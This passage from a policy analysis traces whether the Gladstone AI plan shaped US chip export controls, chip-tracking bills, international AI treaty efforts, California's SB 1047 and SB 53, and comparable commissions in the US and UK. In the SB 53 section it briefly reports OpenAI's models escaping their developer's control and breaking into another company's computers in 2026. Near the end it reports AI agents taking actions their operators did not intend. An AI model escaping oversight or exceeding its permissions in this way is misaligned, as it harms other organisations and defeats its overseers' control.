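The largest change was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which also covered some model weights. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, according to the legal news site JD Supra. ARI describes the rule as sorting countries into three tiers, with free access to American chips for allies, limited access for most other countries, and strict bans for the rest.

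The AI diffusion rule was probably the closest of any government measure after February 2024 to what Gladstone proposed, because it rationed computing power worldwide. But the United States imposed it alone, whereas Gladstone wanted a regime run jointly with allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, would feel bitterly slighted. The rule also applied to a category of chips that Commerce was already controlling, which suggests that it grew out of the department's earlier work, and no public evidence connects it to Gladstone.

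President Trump rescinded the framework in May 2025. According to CNAS (2025), that decision and large AI deals with Gulf states marked a shift from restricting American AI technology to promoting it abroad.

Two items in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still resembled Gladstone's proposals. One was a strategy to "induce allies" to adopt matching export controls, according to WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025). The other was a recommendation to explore location checks for chips, but IAPS is a more likely source for this than Gladstone. In 2024, two IAPS researchers published what one of them calls the first full report on the idea. The think tank has an interest in claiming influence, but it can point to a specific proposal that it sent to the administration before the Action Plan came out. Gladstone AI has not publicly claimed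 anything comparable.

### Selling chips to China

Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under an arrangement with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

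By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly had permission from Washington to buy up to 100,000 H200 chips, though most had to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). With 100,000 of these chips, a company could train a GPT-4 equivalent in about six days, on the assumptions used earlier for the breakout timeline. The target in Gladstone's example was 18 months, and the sales policy was clearly not designed to preserve that kind of margin.

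In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China so far (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Three people told The Information that Kessler had also pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter. In November it stopped shipping them, though it still had US approval (Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

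Under an American proposal of 2026, foreign buyers who wanted more than 1,000 chips for a single project would probably have needed US government approval before they could seek an export licence, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis suggests that this approval step came from an existing American procedure for vetting trusted buyers. The threshold is close to the earlier breakout timeline calculation, which put the number of chips needed to train a GPT-4 equivalent in 18 months at about 1,100, but officials could have chosen a round number like 1,000 for many reasons.

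### The chip bills in Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). A version that Huizenga offered as an amendment that August would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export (House Rules Committee, 2025). Chipmakers would also have to report possible smuggling, and Commerce would study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

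The bill allows several methods, including inspections of data centres, statements from companies and timed signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would itself require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to take very seriously.

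Security is a better objection. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that attackers could exploit the added feature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the quoted clause only rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch, so a manufacturer could apparently still choose to install one.

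The Chip Security Act comes closest to Gladstone's proposal for on-chip monitoring, but its sponsors want to track where chips are. Gladstone's monitoring was meant to detect whether a chip was training a large model. A chip in an approved data centre would satisfy the bill even if it were being used to train the most powerful model in the world. Gladstone AI was also not the only group asking for hardware safeguards. In its advice on the Senate's AI roadmap, the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to require chips with secure hardware for training advanced systems. Gladstone AI did not list chip monitoring among its main requests when it announced its own guide for Congress.

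The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Gladstone's breakout example also has an 18-month figure, but that is the time somebody needs to train a model, and the match is almost certainly a coincidence. A third bill, the Match Act, deals with chipmaking equipment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills by July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Their supporters hoped to attach them to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year. A year earlier, Nvidia had got a similar measure removed from that bill with White House backing.

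In 2026 the politics were different. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, had helped smuggle chips to China. Megaspeed denied it. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, news broke that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, supported the chip bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

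By 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If they pass, Congress will have gone further towards Gladstone's supply-chain proposals than towards anything else in the plan. The Business Times attributes the final push to bipartisan anger at Huang and doubts about Nvidia's compliance, which are much better documented causes than Gladstone's report from nearly three years earlier.

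### A treaty and an agency to check it

The fifth line of effort begins with diplomacy. Harris and colleagues feared that countries would race to build their own advanced AI, increasing the risk of fatal accidents and war. They wanted the United States to state an official position on catastrophic AI risk, raise the subject with heads of state and use foreign aid to build expertise in partner countries. They also wanted the US ambassador to the United Nations to start work on an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI. Mowshowitz did not object to any of this but doubted it would achieve much, and noted that a UN group on AI was already meeting.

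The plan then calls for a treaty that would ideally apply its domestic limits on training everywhere, make cloud providers report to governments and require hardware-based tracking of chips. The International AI Agency would set standards and verify that countries complied, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The United States and its allies would also run an AI Supply Chain Control Regime to keep advanced AI technology from spreading.

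The Trump administration showed little interest in global rules of this kind. In the 2025 Action Plan, it complained that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, WorldECR reported. Its plan to recruit allies for export controls fits Gladstone's supply-chain regime reasonably well, but the US government was already asking allies for such controls before 2024.

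On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to allow outside testing of AI models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and agreed no common limits on risk, so a signatory could do very little and still claim to comply. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

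Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The independent oversight sounds like Gladstone's agency, but a secretary-general's call does not bind member states. Guterres had spoken favourably in June 2023 of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, eight months before Gladstone AI delivered its plan. Neither initiative includes a compute threshold or chip tracking, the parts of Gladstone's treaty that would have been easiest to recognise, and nobody has publicly linked either one to the plan.

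### Rival chips, better algorithms and China

Harris and colleagues conceded that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so weaken America's influence over the supply chain. For this reason, they rejected deeper monitoring than the plan proposes. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* similarly argues that location checks could drive even friendly countries to buy from chipmakers in Europe or Israel.

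China is the harder case. In early 2025 CSIS judged Huawei to be at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. By August 2026 Chinese-made chips were taking over the country's market, James reported, and Beijing was approving H200 imports case by case. Opponents of export controls can reasonably say that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. But Beijing kept rationing American chips after Washington agreed to sell them, so relaxing the controls did not end its drive for independence. It is still unclear how much the controls sped up Chinese chipmakers.

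Better algorithms also make diverted chips harder to detect, because the same work takes fewer of them. At the rate assumed earlier, 140 chips do the work of 1,100 after three years, and at eight chips to a server they fit in 18 servers. Customs officers and location checks have a fair chance of noticing when somebody diverts tens of thousands of chips, but 18 servers are much easier to hide. The controls would still limit who could train the newest and largest models, which need far more chips.

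Mowshowitz's strongest objection was that the plan never explains why China would agree to any of this. To join the treaty, China would need a reason to accept limits written by a country that is also organising its allies to keep chips away from it. If China stayed out, the United States and its allies would be holding back their own developers while China's carried on. He thought Washington could ignore China only if it could cut off China's chip supply completely, which he considered hard to do.

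The Gladstone report acknowledges part of this problem. Its public summary says that geopolitics "may pose a further challenge to coordination". The full text discusses the security dilemma, in which each country hesitates to restrain itself because it fears that its rivals will cheat. The report's list of open challenges for the plan also includes bad incentives and the lack of any reliable way to verify compliance. Mowshowitz found that list curiously short.

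The plan could have been the basis for an offer to China, since a government that ties export licences to monitoring could sell chips to any country willing to accept the monitors. But China would have to trust monitoring devices designed under American rules and built into the chips that run its most important computers. CSIS reports that even close partners of the United States worry about American control through embedded software.

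## California's expert report and the law that followed

In September 2025 California enacted a law on frontier models. This required only a legislature and a governor, whereas the treaty Gladstone AI proposed would have needed the agreement of rival governments. Governor Gavin Newsom publicly linked the law to a report he had commissioned. That report appeared sixteen months after Gladstone AI delivered its own and covers many of the same topics, which makes it the closest comparison available. Gladstone AI also played a small part by supporting an earlier bill.

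### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 on 7 February 2024, nineteen days before Gladstone AI delivered its plan. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Later amendments limited it to models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an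 outside auditor. Owners of very large computing clusters, equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would have to check who was renting them and be able to cut off a training run.

The California Chamber of Commerce called an early version of the bill a catch-22, because developers had to judge a model's safety before training it but could not test a model that did not yet exist. Senate Judiciary Committee staff (2024) replied that developers only had to determine whether they could make that judgement, and those who could not could still train the model under safeguards. An Assembly committee removed this requirement in June. The Chamber's objection applies more strongly to the "Safety Forward" rule that Gladstone AI urged on Congress the same month, which would have made high confidence in a model's safety a condition of developing it.

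### Gladstone AI's support

Gladstone AI formally supported SB 1047. The staff analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April 2024, five weeks after Gladstone AI delivered its plan, lists the firm as one of 41 supporters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed it again in June.

Neither committee's staff cited the Gladstone report in their discussion of the bill, although they drew on other sources about catastrophic risk. They quoted the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in AI training, a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by leading researchers, and a CNAS report on regulating frontier AI. CNAS had published that report in March 2024, the month of Gladstone's launch, so the staff were reading new work on the subject. Other committees also analysed the bill and may have mentioned Gladstone, but these two examined its AI provisions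 in great detail.

The bill was also much weaker than Gladstone's plan, which had proposed a licensing regime and a ban above a compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in 2024 that the bill created neither. The bill's duties began at ten times the compute level at which the plan's example forbids training altogether. Gladstone AI evidently thought a milder law was worth having. Its name on the list is good evidence of what the firm wanted, but does not show that it persuaded any legislator.

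### The veto and the working group

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted at length, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even for basic tasks, and said any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

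That month he asked three prominent academics to prepare a report to help California develop "workable guardrails", based on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading and what risks they posed. Fei-Fei Li co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Jennifer Tour Chayes was dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, ran the Carnegie Endowment. Scholars from the three institutions helped write the report.

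The group finished a draft by March 2025 and named 24 outside reviewers. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such warnings. The group invited comments on the draft before publishing the final version on 17 June.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill. Their main complaint was that outsiders know too little about what AI companies do. They cited an index of 14 major developers, which scored an average of 47% for openness about their models' risks and 31% for openness about how they reduce them. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on the harm its products did, and with oil companies that withheld much of what they knew about climate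 change.

The group proposed making companies disclose more and letting others check what they disclosed, an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would publish their safety and security practices and the results of pre-release tests. Independent evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection, and a new system would collect reports of incidents after release. Officials could use compute thresholds to decide whom the rules covered, but should be able to change both the thresholds and what was measured. Like NTIA a year earlier, the group wanted officials to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

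The group did take Gladstone's two categories of risk seriously. It wrote that evidence of loss of control, and of models' ability to help novices with weapons, had grown even since the March draft. It was more cautious than Gladstone about how likely these dangers were, and noted that experts disagreed. Its account of the risks relied on an international scientific report by 96 experts led by Bengio.

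### How SB 53 changed

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. The state Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, about three weeks before the working group's final report. That version included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers, both drawn from SB 1047. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), Assembly amendments added the main duties on developers: publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, and reporting incidents.

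Trade groups objected to the deadline for incident reports in a letter of 12 July, so Wiener had added at least the reporting requirement to the bill by then, within about six weeks after the Senate vote. The expert report came out during those weeks. The legislature passed the amended bill in September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Working group's advice | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
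|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Written protocol before training | Publish safety and security practices | Large developers publish a framework and must follow it |
| Incidents | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers must report, users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; the public may report too |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations | Consider covering risks that break no law | Protection for reporting violations or catastrophic risks |
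| Outside checks | Mandatory audits | Independent evaluation | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban among its main principles | No ban |
| Who is covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Adjustable thresholds, with caution about using company size | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |

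California's law requires a large developer to publish how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the model's weights, but does not set a minimum standard for any of these. The developer can be fined if it breaks its own published rules.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. California law therefore covers both weaponization and loss of control, which the documents behind the bill trace to the working group and the international report. Neither of the SB 53 analyses mentions Gladstone AI.

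### The connection in writing

In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and printed passages from the report beside the matching provisions. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53". *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) calls the report a roadmap and says the bill "builds on the work of this report". *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, includes a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that the law moved the state towards their principles.

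Citations, borrowed wording and the decision-maker's own account connect California's expert report to the law that followed. The search for Gladstone's influence found none of these in any government measure.

SB 53's rules on incident reporting match the expert report most closely in substance. Bommasani and colleagues proposed combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, to collect as much evidence as possible. SB 1047 would have required reports only from developers. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The working group had also warned that a model may be dangerous inside the company before its release. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the same office a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models.

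### How much the report changed

Wiener had most of these ideas before the working group's report. He had already put safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the 10²⁶ threshold into SB 1047. The ideas were also circulating in New York, where the legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before the California report came out.

The people who credited the report also had reasons to do so, and some of their use of it was surely symbolic. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, and a second veto would have been awkward if the new bill followed the advice of the governor's own experts. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Wiener's office sent out while Newsom was deciding, opens by saying that the bill enacts the group's recommendations. Newsom could present the law as proof that he had been right to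 wait.

An objection that is harder to answer is that Newsom's wish for a milder law may explain both the report and the statute. He chose the group's leaders, including Li, who had publicly argued against SB 1047 in the month before he vetoed it. He also influenced the bill directly, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

The rules on who is covered support this objection. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and then reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small developers can build powerful models. Trade groups quoted that passage against the bill, but Newsom signed it. He apparently objected much less to narrow coverage when the duties were light.

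Legislators also dropped some of what the group wanted. To meet objections, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, excluded contractors from whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, the developer might not have to report it unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* describes release bans, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulator as "politically rejected".

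Still, the timing suggests that Wiener made direct but modest use of the report. He began 2025 with a bill, SB 53, that left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047. After the working group endorsed published safety plans and incident reports, he restored versions of both, but not the ban on releasing dangerous models. The report seems to have settled which parts of the vetoed bill could return, and it contributed a few new details. It also made the bill easier for companies to support. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 followed the group's approach and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Newsom and Wiener might well have reached a similar bargain without the report, but they would have had to work out all the terms themselves.

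### California and Washington

The two reports had clients with different powers. Newsom could sign or veto any bill the legislature passed, so legislators who wanted a law had good reason to read his experts' advice. The State Department bureau that hired Gladstone AI had no power over most of what the plan proposed.

The working group's final report also came at a good time. A bill on the subject had passed one house of the California legislature and was pending in the other, with nearly three months left in the session. Wiener had already steered one frontier AI bill through both houses and was ready to amend another. Gladstone AI, by contrast, published its plan a month before there was even an outline of the main US Senate proposal of 2024, and no member of Congress has publicly adopted the plan as the basis for a bill.

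The working group also asked for far less than Gladstone did. Publishing a safety plan takes little extra work for companies that already write one, and Anthropic said that it and several of its competitors already did. Gladstone wanted the government to decide whether those companies could train their next models, with prison as a possible penalty for disobeying.

The two reports differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which difference mattered most. The two California bills are easier to compare because the state, the author and the governor were the same. Between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of the later bill, Wiener weakened his demands and the governor received a report that supported them. Either change could have been enough to win his signature. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 even though it had a committed author and large majorities and was much milder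 than Gladstone's plan. Gladstone AI is not on either committee's list of supporters for the weaker bill that he signed.

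## Three national reports that governments acted on, at once or after a crisis

California's working group advised a governor who could sign a bill within months. National governments divide power among more people, but some have also acted on reports they commissioned. Two of the three reports below concern AI. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the third led to the largest reorganisation of the US government in half a century.

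### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 through the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. It asked the commission to recommend how the president and Congress should advance AI for national security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, whose companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

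Leaders of several congressional committees chose most of the commission's fifteen members. Two of those committees write the defence act, so the commission was reporting to people who could turn its advice into law.

The commission began work in March 2019 and had received more than 200 briefings by November, when it sent Congress an interim report. Before finishing its work, it released a first set of recommendations in March 2020 and a second, with 35 proposed actions, in July, while Congress was working on the next defence act.

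The commission's staff also did much of the work normally needed to turn a recommendation into law. If a report advises the Pentagon to coordinate its work on new technology, somebody has to decide which official gets the duty, what powers the official needs, which existing law to amend and when the work is due before Congress can vote on it. The staff answered such questions in draft legislative text, which the commission's final report of March 2021 includes in an appendix. A congressional aide could take a passage, have the chamber's lawyers check it and give it to a member to offer as an amendment to the defence act. That act almost always passes, so the amendment did not have to get through Congress on its own.

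Congress put most of the March 2020 recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. One of them was to create a steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology. The act gave the committee almost the same name but only allowed the defence secretary to create it, without requiring it, so it is debatable whether Congress enacted that recommendation or weakened it. Any count of the commission's successes depends on many judgements like this.

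By one estimate, Congress or the executive branch had carried out about 20% of all the commission's recommendations by December 2024. That figure includes executive action and laws other than defence acts, so the share enacted through defence acts was probably lower. The two figures are compatible, because the commission made many more recommendations after March 2020 and some were very expensive. It wanted to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed a new university to train technologists for government service, and green cards for everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university. Congress had adopted none of these proposals by the time of the estimate.

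The best evidence of the commission's influence on policy is in the defence act for fiscal year 2023. Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI when writing guidance for federal agencies, and cited the commission's document by title.

The commission's influence is also easier to trace because more of its work was public. A privacy group sued it for refusing to release information about its meetings, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that it had to hold open meetings and provide its records. Gladstone AI worked for a bureau that publishes little of its reasoning, so part of the apparent difference in influence may only reflect how much of each record is public.

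### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

In July 2024 Peter Kyle, the UK's new technology secretary, appointed the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to raise economic growth and improve public services. Clifford already chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research. UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the written statement announcing the appointment, gave him until September. It also said Kyle's department would set up a unit to support implementation, so the government was preparing to carry out the plan before he had written it.

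The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, made 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted the government to expand its computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. He proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and easier access to power, and a new unit to give Britain a stake in the most advanced AI companies. Many of the other recommendations concerned training, public data and the use of AI in government.

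Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the plan the same day, and ministers answered all 50 recommendations in the UK Government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed with 47 and partially agreed with two. On the remaining one, about copyright rules for AI training, they said only that they had launched a consultation. A minister later told Parliament that the government had accepted all 50 (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*), which was a slight overstatement.

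The government often committed to very little when it answered "Agree". Ministers answered six recommendations on public and private data identically, saying the department would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". On several others, they promised to "scope" options.

### What "met" meant

A year later, the UK government wrote in its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". On that wording, officials measured themselves against what they had promised in January 2025, which was sometimes much less than Clifford had recommended. If they had promised to explore an idea, exploring it could count as meeting the commitment. But Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote in the foreword that the government had met 38 of the actions themselves, and the report does not define "met".

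The government measured its own progress on the plan. The prime minister's data science team built the online dashboard that tracks the plan, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, and Kendall launched it. Her department was responsible for many of the actions and also published the progress report, which mentions no outside check on the total.

The table compares some of Clifford's recommendations with the government's promises and its progress.

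| Recommendation | Government's answer, January 2025 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 | Publish a strategy and start on a new supercomputer | 21 exaflops, with a target of 420 |
| Establish AI Growth Zones | Start with one in Oxfordshire and set out how to choose others | Five designated |
| Speed up the buying of AI for pilot projects | Scope and understand the options | New type of tender developed |
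| Reform copyright rules on text and data mining | Consultation launched | Reform not begun |
| Create a unit to secure a stake in frontier AI | Create it | Unit set up, with up to £500 million |

The computing figures come from the UK Government's infographic on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Capacity had grown tenfold in a year but was still only 5% of the 2030 target. In *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a statement to Parliament, the junior technology minister said the government still had to bring the growth zones "from designation to delivery" (Narayan, 2026).

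Outsiders noticed the same gap. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action* (2026) welcomed the progress but said that many of the actions closest to real-world impact, including scaling up pilots across the country, were still under way. The trade body expected people to judge the plan increasingly by how widely organisations used AI, and less by how many actions were complete on paper. Progress was slowest on regulation, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counted only half of the regulatory recommendations as met. Another law firm, CMS, read the dashboard as showing that work on the copyright reform had not begun (*UK AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026).

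Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had already found shortcomings in the plan in October 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025). The committee was mainly concerned that public bodies lacked people with the skills to use AI.

Some of the achievements in the progress report also began before the plan. The government said one third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service were now AI-assisted, thanks to a fund for diagnostic tools. Clifford had cited that fund in the plan as work already under way. The government launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025, but it was far enough along that January for ministers to promise researchers early access.

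The plan still had much more effect than anyone has traced to Gladstone. Ministers cited it, gave it a budget and used its label, "AI Growth Zones", for a programme. They used the plan directly, at least for the zones and the new unit. For projects already under way, the plan mostly gave ministers another reason to continue.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for AI strategy to a taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

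### The Hart-Rudman Commission

In 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen chartered a commission to review American national security for the next quarter century. Two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman, led it. The commission published a forecast in September 1999, a strategy in April 2000 and proposed reforms on 31 January 2001.

The Hart-Rudman Commission warned in 1999 that the United States would become increasingly vulnerable to attack at home and that military superiority would not help. In 2001 it judged a direct attack on American soil likely within 25 years. It therefore proposed a National Homeland Security Agency to plan and coordinate the government's efforts to protect the country. The agency would be built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and take in the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol, which were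 in different departments.

In March 2001 Mac Thornberry, a Republican representative from Texas, introduced a bill to create the agency, using the commission's name for it. The bill can clearly be traced to the report, but it got no further than hearings. In May President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to oversee work to prepare the country for an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Before September the report had led to a bill and some discussion, but no change in how the government was organised.

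### From the attacks to a department

The attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000 people and made homeland security the government's most urgent concern. But Bush did not immediately adopt the commission's proposal. In October he created an Office of Homeland Security inside the White House, under Tom Ridge, to coordinate the existing agencies. This was closer to the advice of a rival panel led by James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia, which in December 2000 had recommended a White House office for combating terrorism.

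That same month Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for government organisation, introduced a bill with Republican Arlen Specter to create a department based largely on the Hart-Rudman design. In May 2002 Lieberman and Thornberry introduced broader versions in the Senate and House, and Lieberman's committee approved the Senate bill that month. The White House opposed a new department until 6 June, when Bush proposed one himself. By then Congress was also investigating why the intelligence agencies and the FBI had missed signs of the attacks, and Ridge had annoyed many members by declining to testify formally.

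Bush signed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002. The department opened in January 2003 and later absorbed 22 agencies and offices, among them FEMA, the Coast Guard, Customs and the Border Patrol. It also took in the Secret Service and the new Transportation Security Administration, neither of which the commission had proposed to include.

It is very hard to imagine Congress merging so many agencies in 2002 without the political will that the attacks created, since almost every merger took power away from some department or committee. The report provided a workable design, which Thornberry had already put into a bill. Without the report, Congress might still have created a department, but Lieberman would have had much less to start from, and Bush might have kept the White House office for longer. In its June proposal, the administration said it had considered plans from outside studies,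 commissions and members of Congress. That supports the view that the commission had some influence on the final version, but it doesn't show how much.

The attacks did little to advance the commission's other proposals. It had recommended doubling federal research spending by 2010 and abolishing the National Economic Council, but spending did not double by then and the council still exists.

Thornberry's bill was available when Congress wanted a homeland security agency. When the AI incidents of 2026 made lawmakers more willing to act, they had no comparable bill based on the Gladstone plan.

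### Building and forbidding

Clifford and the National Security Commission mostly asked governments to spend money, hire people and set up programmes. Hart and Rudman wanted to rearrange agencies the government already ran. None of these proposals required a private company to stop what it was doing, whereas Gladstone wanted the government to forbid some companies from training their next models. The National Security Commission did recommend one important restriction, that the United States and its allies keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, but this mainly restricted sales to a rival country, and Washington was already pursuing it.

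In Britain, the two kinds of proposal fared differently even under the same ministers. In the statement announcing Clifford's appointment, Kyle promised a law to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Labour had made the same promise in its election manifesto, which gave the idea stronger political backing than any contractor's report could. In its January 2025 response to Clifford, the government again said it would consult on legislation. A year later, the law firm Lewis Silkin found that these promises had produced little binding AI law. The firm suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation discouraged other governments from regulating.

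In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute took actions that their operators had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that the government was spending £115 million on two programmes, one on biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to new security guidance and a bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks, but he did not announce a bill on frontier models.

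Two months later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified gaps that included legal powers to examine models, safety evidence before release, a power to stop dangerous systems, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Gladstone had asked for something similar on each point. The British record therefore suggests that even a willing client and a unit set up to carry out the plan might not have been enough to get Gladstone's licences adopted.

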